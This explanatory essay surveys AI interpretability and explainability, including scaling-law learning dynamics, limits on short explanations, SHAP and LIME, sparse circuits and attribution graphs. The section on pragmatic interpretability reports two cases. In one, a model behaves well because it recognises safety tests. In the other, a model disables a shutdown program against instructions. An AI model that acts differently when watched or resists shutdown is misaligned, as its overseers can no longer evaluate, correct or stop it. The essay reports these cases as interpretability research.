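In 2013 Andrew Saxe, James McClelland and Surya Ganguli showed that a larger linear network, given suitable data and starting weights, behaves like many copies of this equation, one for each pattern in the data. Suppose one pattern has strength 4, another has strength 1, and p₀ is 0.001 for both. By time 1.04 the network has learned half of the strong pattern but less than 1% of the weak one. It doesn't learn half of the weak pattern until time 3.45. As a result, the loss falls, stays flat for a while and falls again.

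The equations also show that the steps appear because each weight's growth rate depends on the size of the other, so both grow slowly while they are small. With a single weight, the rate of change would be just s − w₁, and the network would close half the remaining gap in the same time for every pattern, strong or weak. This explanation is both mathematical and intuitive, as Simon and colleagues require, and someone who understands it can predict without calculating that smaller starting weights will make the flat stretches longer.

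The same equations suggest how a smooth scaling law might arise. If there are thousands of patterns to learn, with the second pattern half as strong as the first, the third a third as strong, and so on, then the hundredth takes roughly a hundred times as long to learn as the first. Once K patterns have been learned, the remaining loss is about 1/(2K), so training ten times as long cuts the loss to roughly a tenth. Together, the thousands of separate steps form a smooth curve. But this is only a possible explanation, like Schelling's for a city. The curve relates loss to training time, whereas the terms in the scaling law depend on N and D, and researchers would still need evidence that language models learn this way.

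Simon and colleagues also want learning mechanics to be "humble", meaning explicit about what it cannot describe. Physicists teach a theory's limits along with the theory. Simon and colleagues expect theirs to break down for many small or hand-made networks, and they accept this in order to have a simple picture of large ones.

### Partial understanding put to work

People who must decide what to do about a particular AI system cannot wait for a theory of all networks. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Nanda (2025) announced that his team at Google DeepMind had given up on fully reverse-engineering networks and would instead work directly on problems that matter for safety, measuring its progress on test tasks.

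The team bases this approach partly on an episode at Anthropic. When Anthropic ran its existing safety tests on its language model Claude Sonnet 4.5, the rate of bad behaviour had dropped to 0%, because the model had become much better at recognising tests and behaved well in them. Researchers identified a pattern in the network's internal activity that went with recognising a test. When they subtracted this pattern while the model was running, bad behaviour appeared in about 8% of cases. They could therefore show that the 0% was misleading without having a full account of the network. Subtracting the pattern only partly solved the problem, so the 8% is not an exact figure for how often the model behaves badly when it does not suspect a test.

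*A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* also describes a simple account that passed a test. While solving a series of mathematics problems, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro learned that it would be shut down before it could finish. It sometimes disabled the shutdown program, even when instructed to allow the shutdown. This could have been a sign of a dangerous wish to survive. The researchers read the model's written reasoning and found a more mundane explanation, that the model was confused about which of two conflicting instructions took priority. If so, clearer instructions should solve the problem. Once the researchers stated that shutdown took priority, the model always complied.

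The team had less success with sparse autoencoders. It expected classifiers built from the features these tools extract to perform better on unfamiliar data, but they mostly did not. The team concluded that it should have tested the tools on useful tasks much earlier, when it was mainly measuring how well they reconstructed the network's activity.

*A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* attributes the field's successes to "highly-incomplete but useful understanding". Some researchers object that a method can be useful without providing any understanding. *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* gives the example of tools that describe a network's internal activity in words. Such a tool might report that a model was thinking about being tested when nothing in the activity corresponds to this. *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* defends trying to understand networks fully, partly because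 knowing the mechanism makes it much easier to find out what is really happening. AI Frontiers' *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* doubts that anyone can explain a terabyte-sized model briefly enough for people to grasp.

In the shutdown case, the researchers' account correctly predicted what would happen when they changed something, which answers the charge that the pragmatists' accounts are merely useful. But the test covered only one situation, so it doesn't show that confusion will be the reason the next time a model resists shutdown.

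### Do users know where the account fails?

This view depends on people knowing the limits of the simple account, and users of AI explanations seldom do. Sullivan (2024) raises this objection in *SIDEs*, although she agrees that false models can give understanding.

Sullivan contrasts the gas law with a model of nitrogen pollution that the Dutch health institute RIVM built in 2021. To save computing, the institute treated nitrogen from roads as spreading only 5 kilometres, while nitrogen from farms could travel much further. This put too much of the blame on farms, and the institute later removed the simplification. Physicists can check the gas law by deriving a fuller equation, adding as many terms as they like, and seeing that the extra terms hardly matter at low pressure. Sullivan finds that the leading methods for explaining AI, such as LIME, often fail this standard of distorting only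 what makes no difference, though she thinks researchers can improve them.

A refused applicant is also worse off than a physicist because she cannot check the simple account she is given. Her letter lists three reasons, but she has no fuller equation to compare them with and cannot run the network to see whether a fourth reason mattered more.

Fleisher would reply that this is a fault of today's methods and of how organisations use them. Researchers have to test an explanation as they would any scientific model, and withhold it if it fails. Páez asks for tests on the intended users, but these are still unusual. He cites a survey of 117 papers on explanations that tell people what they would have to change to get a different result. Only 36 of those papers included a study with users.

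Developers can also check a simple account against the full system in a way most scientists cannot. A biologist cannot rerun evolution, but the bank can put any application through both its network and the surrogate tree and record where they disagree. The tree described earlier had a fidelity of 94% but approved far too many southerners. Printing a warning about this beside the tree would stop it from misleading the auditor about the two districts.

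The warning would protect her from a mistake, but she still wouldn't know why the network refuses so many southerners, because the tree fails on the people she is asking about. The bank would also have to think of comparing the districts. If the tree were wrong about people who had recently changed jobs, and nobody thought to check them separately, the 94% would look just as reassuring.

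## Whether a short account of a complex system can be accurate

The bank could keep looking for a tree that is as short as the first but right about everybody. Rao (2025), in *The Limits of AI Explainability*, argues that no such tree exists for a sufficiently complex system, and states theorems about how accurate an explanation of a given length can be. Some of these theorems follow directly from the definitions, and several of the more striking ones have faulty proofs.

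### Explanation as a shorter program

Rao treats an AI system as a function f that assigns an output to every input. An explanation is another function g that takes the same inputs, approximates f's outputs, and is simple enough for people to interpret. He measures simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, K(g), the length in bits of the shortest program that computes g. The choice of programming language matters little, because translating a program from one language to another adds at most a fixed number of bits.

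Two quantities then describe the trade-off between length and accuracy:

- ε(k) is the smallest error that an explanation of at most k bits can achieve.
- κ(δ) is the length of the shortest explanation whose error is at most δ.

The error can be the average disagreement over the inputs that occur in practice, or the largest disagreement on any possible input.

Let K(f) be the length of the shortest program that computes a function f. Under Rao's complexity gap theorem, any explanation significantly shorter than K(f) must differ from f on at least one input. If a shorter explanation g agreed with f on every input, the program for g would also compute f, which contradicts the definition of K(f).

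The proof is brief because the definition almost contains the conclusion. Rudin makes the same point without mathematics, arguing that a simplified explanation of a black box must be wrong somewhere. Neither argument shows how often or how badly such an explanation is wrong.

### Ten yes-or-no questions

Suppose a small lender asks applicants ten yes-or-no questions, which can be answered in 2¹⁰ = 1,024 ways. Its system approves anyone who answers yes to at least six and rejects everyone else, except that it does the opposite for ten of those 1,024 sets of answers, which have nothing in common.

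The rule "approve if six or more answers are yes" is right on 1,014 forms, or 99% of them. To make the account exact, someone has to say which ten forms are the exceptions. There are about 3.3 × 10²³ ways to choose ten forms from 1,024, so this takes

log₂(3.3 × 10²³) ≈ 78 bits,

or nearly 8 bits for each exception. The last 1% of accuracy may well cost more than the first 99%.

A system that had decided every form by coin toss would be much harder to describe. There are 2¹⁰²⁴ possible systems but fewer than 2¹⁰⁰⁰ programs shorter than 1,000 bits, so fewer than one system in 16 million has an exact description that short. For nearly all of them, the best exact account is more or less the full table.

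Rao's proof that a short account must get at least a quarter of the cases wrong works only for accounts up to about 18% of the table's length. Rao goes further and claims the same for any account even slightly shorter than the table, which is false. Someone could record the decisions on the first 614 forms and guess "refuse" for the other 410. This takes about 614 bits and gets about 205 forms wrong, or 20%.

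The share of applicants a rule gets right also depends on which forms they send in, so it can differ from the share of forms the rule gets right. If 30% of the lender's applicants send in one of the ten exceptional forms, the one-line rule gets 30% of applicants wrong. If nobody sends one in, the rule is never wrong in practice, although it is shorter than the exact account. Rao overlooks this last case when claiming in a lemma that every explanation shorter than K(f) has an average error above zero.

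### How long must an explanation be?

Most AI systems take more input than ten yes-or-no answers. For inputs that vary continuously, Rao considers functions whose steepness is at most L, so that moving the input by a distance t changes the output by at most L × t. He shows how to explain any such function by dividing the space of inputs into a grid of small cells and recording the output at the centre of each. With d inputs, keeping the error below δ takes about L√d/(2δ) cells along each side of the grid, so the total number of cells grows exponentially with d.

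Rao's proof shows that a list this long is enough, but a much shorter account may exist. For example, a score that averages forty facts is smooth and can be written on one line. The proof therefore does not establish his conclusion that systems with many inputs are especially hard to explain.

He offers a second theorem to show that the exponential growth is unavoidable. The theorem is stated for every smooth function, but the average of forty facts is a counterexample. Even if the theorem were true, it would require only about d × log₂(L/δ) bits, which isn't exponential growth.

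A sound argument does exist for the hardest functions. With L = 1 and δ = 0.1, we can divide the space into cells 0.2 wide and consider functions that bulge either up or down by about 0.1 in each cell. No explanation can be within the permitted error of two such functions, so each function needs its own explanation, and telling them all apart takes about one bit per cell.

| Number of inputs | Cells in Rao's grid | Bits that the hardest functions need |
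| --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 64 | about 25 |
| 10 | about 1 trillion | about 10 million |
| 40 | about 10⁶⁰ | about 10²⁸ |

The bank's network has forty inputs, but it cannot be one of these hardest functions, because its weights and a short program to run them describe it exactly. The weights take up 1.6 million bits, so K(f) cannot be much larger than that. Even a terabyte of weights is only 8 × 10¹² bits. The exponential growth applies to functions far more complicated than any network people have built.

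Rao also gives a more hopeful result for average error. If a system's real inputs have 1,000 measurements but lie close to a surface with only 10 dimensions, the relevant exponent is 10. Loan applications probably have some such structure, since income, debts and address tend to be correlated.

Mayrhuber, Hu and Winkler tested something close to κ(δ) on formulas small enough to put into words. In *Evolving Explanations* (2026), they fitted formulas of 3 to 17 symbols to five datasets. A language model first described each formula in one sentence about its overall trend. A second copy of the model then had to reconstruct the formula from the description alone. The description passed if the two formulas agreed closely on 200 test inputs. If it failed, the first copy added more detail.

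The procedure succeeded in 84% of 250 runs, and in 57% it needed only the first or second of five levels of detail. Longer formulas tended to need more detail, but the correlation was only 0.28. A description has to convey the formula's numbers to pass such a strict test, so many of the successful descriptions probably came close to restating the formula in words. Mayrhuber and colleagues did not test whether people found the descriptions helpful.

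One of their datasets also shows that an exact account can be less informative than it seems. The data came from a formula with four variables, but the fitted formula just multiplied two of them, with an R² of 0.997. All 50 runs on this dataset ended with a description that passed, sometimes after less detailed ones had failed. But a description of that product could not mention the parts of the original formula that the fit had left out.

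### Smaller regions and impossible regulations

An explanation that has to be accurate for fewer inputs never needs to be longer, and Rao argues that restricting it to the neighbourhood of one input can make it much shorter. He claims that its length then grows only with the logarithm of L × r/δ, where r is the radius of the neighbourhood.

Rao's proof works if the neighbourhood is so small that the output hardly changes within it. The explanation is then a single number. The bank could tell the refused applicant that everyone very similar to her scores about 0.52, which would be accurate but would not help her get a loan. For larger neighbourhoods, Rao imagines a program that looks up the right value for each part, but he doesn't count the bits needed to store those values. Local explanations may still be much shorter than global ones in practice, as LIME's formulas are, but this theorem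 doesn't establish how much shorter.

Rao's best-known claim is that no regulatory framework can simultaneously pursue unrestricted AI capabilities, explanations that people can interpret, and negligible error in those explanations. A regulator would have to limit the complexity of AI systems, accept more than negligible error, or stop requiring explanations that people can follow.

The proof relies on an earlier theorem that an explanation that is too short has a worst-case error at least as large as the smallest difference between two possible outputs. For the small lender, whose system outputs only yes or no, getting one form out of 1,024 wrong is enough to produce that error. For a score that can take any value between 0 and 1, two outputs can be arbitrarily close, so the guaranteed minimum is zero. Rao also says that the error becomes significant as systems grow more complex, but the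 theorem does not imply that it grows.

A weaker claim does follow from the definition of κ. If a regulator limits both the length and the error of an explanation, some systems may be unable to comply. No general method can identify those systems because, as Rao acknowledges, Kolmogorov complexity is uncomputable. Failing to find a short, accurate account does not show that the demand is impossible to meet, although finding one shows that it is reasonable.

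Rao recommends that regulators say how much error they will accept, and for what purpose, instead of asking for "full explainability". This advice is sensible even without the theorem.

### Imitating a system or explaining a fact about it

All these theorems are about explanations that imitate the system. In Rao's framework, an explanation takes the same inputs as the system and is meant to return the same outputs. The auditor who asks why the bank approves fewer southerners wants to know why one fact about the network is true, rather than to get a second model for scoring applicants.

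The reason for such a fact can be short even if the system has no short description. Suppose another lender uses the same ten questions, and its system reverses its decision whenever someone reverses all ten answers. Otherwise its decisions follow no pattern. An exact description of the system would take about 512 bits, one for each pair of opposite forms.

But anyone can explain why the system approves exactly half of the possible forms. The 1,024 forms make 512 pairs of opposites, and the system approves one form in each pair. This explanation is complete, and it cannot predict a single decision. Rao's theorems don't apply to it. (Pairing opposites also explains why ARC's circuit always outputs TRUE.)

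Some such facts may have no short explanation. If the lender had decided each form by tossing a coin and approved 530 of them, the list of tosses might be the best explanation of that number. ARC hasn't found a short explanation for the 95.3% accuracy of its 432-weight model. The bank's 18-point gap could have one reason or thirty, and we can't tell which from the network's complexity.

### Short rules with no shortcut

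Kolmogorov complexity also ignores how long a program takes to run, so a system can have a very short description and still be hard to understand. Stephen Wolfram's Rule 30 is a standard example. It starts with a row of white cells and one black cell, and each new row depends on the one before. A cell turns black if exactly one of these statements is true:

- its left neighbour was black;
- the cell itself or its right neighbour was black, or both were.

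The middle column, starting with that first black cell, goes black, black, white, black, black, black, white, white, and nobody has found a pattern in it. By Rao's measure, the two-line rule is a short and perfect explanation of every cell. But the only known way to find the colour of a cell a million rows down is to do essentially all the work of running the rule. Wolfram calls this computational irreducibility.

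In *What's Really Going On in Machine Learning*, Wolfram (2024) built very simple systems that can learn. He concluded that training, much like evolution, searches through complicated behaviour until it finds some that happens to do the task, rather than constructing a neat mechanism. If he is right, people should not expect the kind of general explanation of how trained networks work that science usually provides.

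Wolfram's argument is a good reason to doubt that every detail of a network has a simple explanation. But an irreducible system can still have features that are easy to explain. In Rule 30, the pattern grows by one cell on each side in every row, and anyone can confirm this from the rule. ARC would treat the colours in the middle column as random until somebody found a pattern, and estimate that half are black. So the argument doesn't settle whether the facts people care about can be explained simply.

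### A terabyte in a paragraph

Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott make a more practical objection in a 2025 AI Frontiers essay. An advanced model's weights take up terabytes, while an explanation a person can hold in mind is perhaps a paragraph, or less than a kilobyte, so the explanation would have to be a billion times smaller. If a paragraph captured what the model does, they argue, developers could probably replace the model with something far simpler. They quote Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, who said in 2018 that if simple rules could recognise a pedestrian, the problem would have been solved long ago.

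This argument restates the complexity gap theorem in everyday terms and has the same limits. It gives strong reason to doubt that a paragraph could reproduce the model, but little reason to doubt that one could explain a particular behaviour. The size of the file may also overstate the model's complexity. Hendrycks and Hiscott themselves point out that models often keep much the same overall behaviour after researchers remove entire layers.

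Their point about edge cases is harder to answer. They argue that much of a model's complexity handles unusual cases that no simple rule covers, and that these are often the dangerous ones. A summary keeps the general pattern and drops the exceptions. The small lender's one-line rule is 99% accurate but doesn't show which ten forms it gets wrong. Someone who needs a guarantee about those forms needs the other 78 bits.

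Hendrycks and Hiscott also think research on networks' mechanisms has a poor record. In 2023, for example, DeepMind researchers spent months studying how Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion weights, performs one task. They found a group of components that seemed to be responsible, but these explained the behaviour less well when the task's format changed slightly.

Hendrycks and Hiscott prefer instead to study patterns of activity across many neurons, as meteorologists study pressure systems rather than single molecules. Researchers have used such patterns to make models more honest, for instance. So Hendrycks and Hiscott think short accounts can be useful, but they expect the useful ones to describe a model's broad characteristics rather than its smallest parts.

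Ayonrinde and Jaburi are more hopeful about the mechanisms. In *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025), they consider whether networks might rely on "alien concepts" that nobody could translate into human terms. Under their Principle of Explanatory Optimism, such concepts are not a serious obstacle. The strong form of the principle is that people can understand everything important for the behaviour of a suitable class of intelligent systems, and the weak form is that they can understand most of it.

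People may take as long as they need to understand a complex system, and they may use memory aids, other tools and good explanations. They aren't expected to understand it from a single paragraph. The hope is that human understanding is universal in roughly the way that computers are, since any general-purpose computer can simulate any other, given enough time and memory.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi present the principle as a conjecture and don't argue that it is true. The comparison with computers doesn't support it either, because a clerk with enough paper and patience could work through the bank's network one multiplication at a time and never learn why it refuses southerners. Ayonrinde and Jaburi distinguish processing a description from understanding it, noting that a zip file is shorter than the original but no clearer. Even if the weak principle is true, Hendrycks and Hiscott's worry could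 still be justified, because the behaviour that people can't understand might include the dangerous exceptions.

### Networks built to be read

The best evidence that parts of a real network can have short and accurate explanations comes from networks designed to be easy to explain. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained small language models on Python code while forcing most of the weights to be zero, in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*. In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero, so each unit had few connections.

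The OpenAI researchers then set 20 simple tasks, such as closing a piece of quoted text with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. For each task, they removed as much of the network as they could while keeping its performance above a fixed standard. The remaining part is called a circuit. On average, the circuits were about 16 times smaller than those from an ordinary network that predicted code equally well. The researchers could make a circuit as accurate as they liked by allowing more connections, which is the trade-off Rao describes.

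The circuit for quotation marks has 12 nodes and 9 connections, and a few sentences can describe how it works. One unit detects a quotation mark, and another registers whether it is single or double. A later part of the network finds the position where the first unit was active and copies the type of mark the second unit registered. The model then produces the matching mark.

A small circuit might do a task differently from the full network, because pruning selects any small circuit that works. To check for this, Gao and colleagues disabled only the circuits in the full network, and performance on the tasks fell severely.

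Another circuit, with 7 nodes and 4 connections, provided a better test. It decides whether a Python list needs one closing bracket or two. The model gives each opening bracket a signal, averages the signal over all the text so far, and closes two brackets if the average is high enough. Suppose the cut-off is 0.15. Two opening brackets in a text of ten symbols give an average of 0.2, so the model correctly closes both. If the list runs to forty symbols, the same two brackets give an average of 0.05, and the model will wrongly close only one.

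The researchers predicted this mistake from the circuit and then found it in the full network. Ordinary networks of similar ability made the same mistake. This short explanation led the researchers to an unusual case they might not have thought to test, whereas Hendrycks and Hiscott expect short explanations to hide such cases.

These successes are still narrow. Gao and colleagues chose three circuits because they looked simple, and spent about a day interpreting each one by hand. Their explanation of the quotation-mark circuit covers only 9 of the 41 connections between its main components and the rest of the network. At a fixed size, making a network sparser also makes it less capable. Larger networks improve this trade-off, but the researchers could not keep the circuits readable beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights. They think sparse networks of this kind are unlikely ever to match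 the most capable models.

Later work suggests the readability comes from the unusual training. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) reports that a substantial fraction of the non-zero weights in sparse networks can be explained individually, a far larger fraction than in ordinary networks. The bank could therefore try training its next scoring network this way. To explain its current network, it would need something like the "bridges" Gao and colleagues built to translate between an ordinary network and a sparse copy, and they describe those results as preliminary.

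## Whether explanations of single decisions add up to an account of the whole

Gao and colleagues spent about a day interpreting each of their circuits. Much of the software for explaining AI avoids that work by explaining one decision at a time, without looking inside the network. The bank could run such software on all 10,000 of its past applications overnight, but the auditor would still need to explain the 18-point gap. Whether she can do that by combining the 10,000 local explanations depends on what each one means.

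### Two ways to explain one decision

LIME and SHAP are the methods from which much of this work started. LIME, as Fleisher's example showed, has the network score many altered copies of an application and fits a simple formula to the results. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, define the best formula as the g that minimises

L(f, g, π) + Ω(g).

- f is the network.
- L is the formula's error near the application. It adds up the squared differences between f and g over the altered copies, giving each copy a weight π.
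- π shrinks with distance from the original. A copy at a distance σ gets a weight of 0.37, and one twice as far away gets 0.02, so whoever chooses σ decides what counts as near.
- Ω is a penalty for complexity. It can be zero for formulas that use at most six facts, say, and infinite for longer ones.

Ribeiro and colleagues tested LIME on models simple enough that they knew which words each one relied on, and LIME found more than 90% of those words. They also warned that a formula faithful near one input may not be faithful elsewhere, because features that matter overall may not matter locally, and vice versa.

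SHAP divides a score among the facts that produced it. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, based it on a rule from game theory, Lloyd Shapley's method of sharing a team's winnings among its members. Suppose the bank's network used only debt and tenancy. The average applicant scores 0.58, applicants with this woman's debt average 0.54, those with her short tenancy average 0.57, and she scores 0.52. How much debt seems to matter depends on which fact we look at first:

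| Order | Debt | Tenancy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Debt first | −0.04 | −0.02 |
| Tenancy first | −0.05 | −0.01 |
| Average | −0.045 | −0.015 |

The averages are the SHAP values, and they add up to −0.06, the difference between her score and the average. For M facts, the value of fact i is

φᵢ = sum over S of [ |S|! × (M − |S| − 1)! ÷ M! ] × [ v(S and i) − v(S) ].

S runs over every set of the other facts, |S| is the number of facts in it, and v(S) is the average score of people who match her on those facts. The first bracket is the share of orderings in which exactly the facts in S come before i. Forty facts can be ordered in about 8 × 10⁴⁷ ways, so software usually estimates the values.

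Lundberg and Lee showed that only this division has three properties together. The values add up to the right total, a missing fact gets zero, and a fact's value doesn't fall if the model changes so that the fact contributes at least as much as before, whatever the other facts are.

### How reliable the attributions are

People often take a positive SHAP value to mean that raising the input would raise the model's output. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) proved in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* that this inference is unsafe. Suppose a model computes x² − x, and x is spread evenly between −1.5 and 1.5. The average output is 0.75. At x = 1 the output is 0, so the SHAP value of x is −0.75, even though raising x to 1.1 would raise the output to 0.11. The value is negative because SHAP compares x = 1 with distant inputs such as −1.5, where the output is 3.75.

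Their theorem covers any method whose values add up the way SHAP's do and which treats each fact separately when the model does. If the model could be any reasonably flexible function, someone who sees only the value for one fact can do no better than guess how the output responds to small changes in that fact. Even a value of zero doesn't mean the fact has no effect.

The theorem is about the worst case, so Bilodeau and colleagues also trained ordinary networks on eight datasets. SHAP did about as well as guessing at showing which way to change a fact and at showing whether the fact mattered. LIME and simple slopes could do better on tables of data, though no method beat guessing on images. Bilodeau and colleagues recommend changing the input and running the model again, which the bank can easily do for a refused applicant.

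LIME draws its altered copies at random, so its explanation of the same decision can change from run to run. *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* (2026) reports that running LIME a second time changed its ranking of facts more than sorting a continuous fact into bands did. SHAP's values varied less between runs, although the comparison used one dataset and one continuous fact. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) also found SHAP steadier than LIME.

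Different methods also often disagree about the same decision. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) cites a comparison of six methods in which the median correlation between their rankings was below 0.5. It argues that much of this disagreement is unsurprising because the methods compute different quantities. For example, a slope describes a small change, while a SHAP value describes a difference from the average. An auditor who confuses the two will draw wrong conclusions, even though neither is wrong.

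Retraining can also make explanations unstable. In *The Attribution Impossibility*, a preprint by independent researchers, Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026) report that rankings of facts by SHAP value were unstable in 68% of 77 public datasets when they retrained the model with a different random seed. If income and the ratio of debt to income rise and fall together, one network may rely mostly on income and a retrained one mostly on the ratio. SHAP may describe each network correctly, but the bank shouldn't treat the ranking from one network as a fact about borrowers. Caraker and colleagues suggest averaging over many retrained models, which gives a stable ranking but leaves ties between facts that can stand in for each other.

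In *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions*, Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025) ask how much one local explanation reveals about the rest of the function. They start with every function the model might be, given its output for one applicant, and keep only those that would also have the same explanation. They call the explanation informative if the remaining set is less complex than the original set, as measured by how well its functions can fit random data. SHAP fails this test if the model might be a decision tree of any depth, and slopes fail it if the model might be any smooth function. Both pass under stronger assumptions, such as that the trees are shallow or that the functions bend only gently.

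A thousand slopes would not remove the difficulty, because a flexible enough function could still do anything between the thousand points. Günther and colleagues suggest that a developer could instead assure people that an explanation holds throughout a neighbourhood of points. Rao also considered explanations of regions, though his proof works only for very small ones. The results of Günther and colleagues are discouraging for an outsider who receives a single explanation and knows little else. The bank is better placed because it can check any explanation against the network.

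### An average that describes nobody

Even perfectly accurate local explanations can mislead when someone averages them. Take a model with two inputs, each +1 or −1, that multiplies them:

f(x₁, x₂) = x₁ · x₂

| x₁ | x₂ | Output | Effect of each unit of x₁ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| +1 | +1 | +1 | +1 |
| −1 | +1 | −1 | +1 |
| +1 | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| −1 | −1 | +1 | −1 |

The effect of x₁ is the value of x₂. Switching x₁ reverses the output every time, but if the four cases are equally common, its average effect is zero. Someone who looked only at the average could conclude that x₁ does nothing.

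The usual remedy is to average the sizes of the effects and ignore their signs. Both averages are 1, so both inputs look important. But a model that adds its inputs, x₁ + x₂, has the same averages, so a chart of average sizes would look the same for both models, even though raising x₁ always raises the output in the additive one.

Researchers have extended SHAP to give pairs of facts their own values, which would reveal the interaction here. But forty facts form 780 pairs, plus 9,880 groups of three if three facts can interact, so the global account would no longer be short.

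Statisticians know the general problem well. *Context-Adaptive Inference* (Yao, Jia and colleagues, 2026) describes "phantom populations", in which one model fitted to several groups describes an average case that matches none of them. It also discusses Simpson's paradox, in which a trend across a whole population reverses within its subgroups. The remedy for both is to find out which groups differ before averaging.

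### Dividing the bank's gap

SHAP values do add up exactly in one way that would help the auditor. She could apply SHAP to the network's decisions instead of its scores, counting an approval as 1 and a refusal as 0. For each applicant, the forty values would add up to that applicant's decision minus the overall approval rate. Averaging within each district and subtracting gives

0.62 − 0.44 = 0.18 = sum over the forty facts of (average value in the north − average value in the south).

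Suppose tenancy accounts for 0.11 of this, debt for 0.04 and the other 38 facts for 0.03 together. The auditor would then have good reason to investigate tenancy. If every fact accounted for less than 0.01, she would have reason to suspect many small effects instead. This division keeps the sign of each contribution and compares two groups she chose in advance, so it avoids the zero that comes from averaging over everyone.

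She still couldn't conclude that the gap would shrink by 11 points if the network ignored tenancy. In the multiplying model, the average output is 1 when x₁ and x₂ are both +1, compared with 0 overall, and SHAP attributes half of that difference to each input. But replacing either input with a random one would remove the whole difference. To find out what tenancy does, the bank would have to change the tenancies in its records and run the network again.

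### Choosing cases and merging rules

Ribeiro and colleagues expected people to look at a few well-chosen explanations rather than an average, and their method SP-LIME chooses them. It first scores each fact by how much weight it has across the local explanations, ignoring whether those weights are positive or negative. It then picks the case whose explanation covers the facts with the highest total score, then the case that adds the most to that total, until it reaches the number of cases a person is willing to read. This greedy selection guarantees at least about 63% of the highest total possible with that number of cases.

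They tested it on a classifier that sorted online messages into those about atheism and those about Christianity. It classified 94% of held-out messages correctly, but the explanations showed that it relied on words like "Posting", which came from the message headers. On a new collection of web pages, it was right only 57.3% of the time. A second classifier, trained on cleaned messages, did worse on the original test but classified 69.0% of the web pages correctly. People who saw explanations for six messages were good at telling which classifier would do better on new material, and SP-LIME's selection of messages helped them considerably more than a random selection.

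A few cases were enough to expose this fault because the same meaningless words kept appearing, but a few cases wouldn't reliably expose an interaction. In the multiplying model, every explanation gives both inputs equal weight once the signs are removed, so the first case already covers both inputs. SP-LIME therefore doesn't favor a second case in which the effect is reversed.

GLocalX, which Mattia Setzu and colleagues published in 2021, merges explanations instead of selecting them. It starts with local rules such as "if debt is above 20,000 and tenancy is under a year, refuse". It then combines similar rules step by step, balancing accuracy against length, until a short list covers the whole range of inputs. Because a single rule can include both debt and tenancy, it can preserve an interaction between them that averages would lose. In their experiments, GLocalX imitated several opaque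 models about as well as methods that build a global surrogate directly. The result is still a surrogate, so the auditor would have to check it separately for the south, as she would the bank's tree.

Selecting cases is also a way to explain agents, systems that take a long series of actions, such as a program that plays Pac-Man. Nobody wants to watch thousands of games. In 2018 Dan Amir and Ofra Amir published HIGHLIGHTS, which makes a short video of the moments that matter most by the agent's own estimates:

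importance of a situation = expected reward of the best action − expected reward of the worst action.

If the agent expects 200 points from its best move and 20 from its worst, the moment scores 180. If it expects about 100 from every move, the moment scores almost nothing. People who saw these summaries judged the agents' abilities more accurately than people who saw randomly chosen clips. But the summaries can leave out the agent's worst misunderstandings. If the agent fails to notice that one move is fatal, it will rate all its moves about equally, and the moment will be left out of the video.

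### When the whole is easier than the part

Bassan, Amir and Katz (2024) show in *Local vs. Global Interpretability* that, for some precisely defined explanations, explaining every decision is easier than explaining one.

They define a sufficient reason for a decision as a set of facts that settles it, whatever the other facts are. A global sufficient reason is a set of facts that settles every decision, so the facts outside it never affect the decision about anyone.

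Without its exceptions, the small lender's rule approves anyone who answers yes to at least six of ten questions. An applicant who answers yes to all ten has 210 smallest sufficient reasons, because any six of her answers are enough for approval. The rule has only one global sufficient reason, the full set of ten questions, because each question can change the decision for some applicant.

Bassan and colleagues prove that any model whose decisions vary has only one minimal global sufficient reason, meaning a minimal set of facts that settles every decision. If two sets of facts each settle every decision, only the facts in both sets can matter. A program can therefore start with all the facts, discard unnecessary ones in any order, and always end with the same set. A single decision can have exponentially many minimal sufficient reasons, so the order affects the result, and finding the smallest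 set may require searching a huge number of combinations.

The type of model also matters:

| Model | Smallest sufficient reason for one decision | Smallest global sufficient reason |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Linear model | Quick to find | Hard (coNP-complete) |
| Decision tree | Hard (NP-complete) | Quick to find |
| Neural network | Harder still (Σ₂ᵖ-complete) | Hard (coNP-complete) |

"Hard" here means that the time any known method needs can grow exponentially with the size of the model. Linear models reverse the pattern. For one applicant, the weights show how much each answer contributed, so a program can collect the answers that contributed most until the rest couldn't change the outcome. To find a global reason, it has to check whether any combination of the remaining answers could ever change the outcome, which is as hard as finding numbers in a long list that add up to a given total.

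With a network, too, a question about every decision can be harder to answer than a question about one. To check whether changing one fact alone could reverse a particular decision, the bank can change that fact and run the network again. Proving that the fact could reverse every decision is another hard problem.

These results also give an exact sense in which local explanations add up. Suppose someone lists, for every possible applicant, each fact that could reverse the decision on its own. Together, these facts make up the minimal global sufficient reason. But forty yes-or-no facts allow about a trillion different applicants, so a list based on 10,000 past applicants could miss a fact that matters only in rare cases.

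The answer may not be very useful even once someone has it. For the small lender, the answer is that all ten questions matter, which leaves out the need for six yes answers. Bassan and colleagues measure how hard an explanation is to compute, but not how much anyone learns from it.

### One prompt at a time

The same question arises on a larger scale for language models. Anthropic's *Circuit Tracing* introduced attribution graphs in 2025 as a way to follow a model's internal steps on a given prompt. The researchers replace part of the model with easier-to-interpret components trained to imitate that part. They then trace which components influenced which others between the prompt and the next word. In the best-known example, the prompt asks for the capital of the state containing Dallas. Components associated with Texas become active first, then make the answer "Austin" more likely.

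Anthropic's researchers say that their graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that the examples they published are successes. The original graphs also take as given the model's attention, which determines which earlier words the model draws on at each step. They therefore show what the model did with those words but not why it used them. The researchers acknowledged from the start that this made the graphs useless for many prompts, and they later developed a method to explain attention too.

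A graph is local in much the same way as a LIME formula. *ADAG* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) builds its graphs by treating each non-linear step in the network as multiplication by a constant calculated for one input. The constants will be different for another prompt, and the graph may be too.

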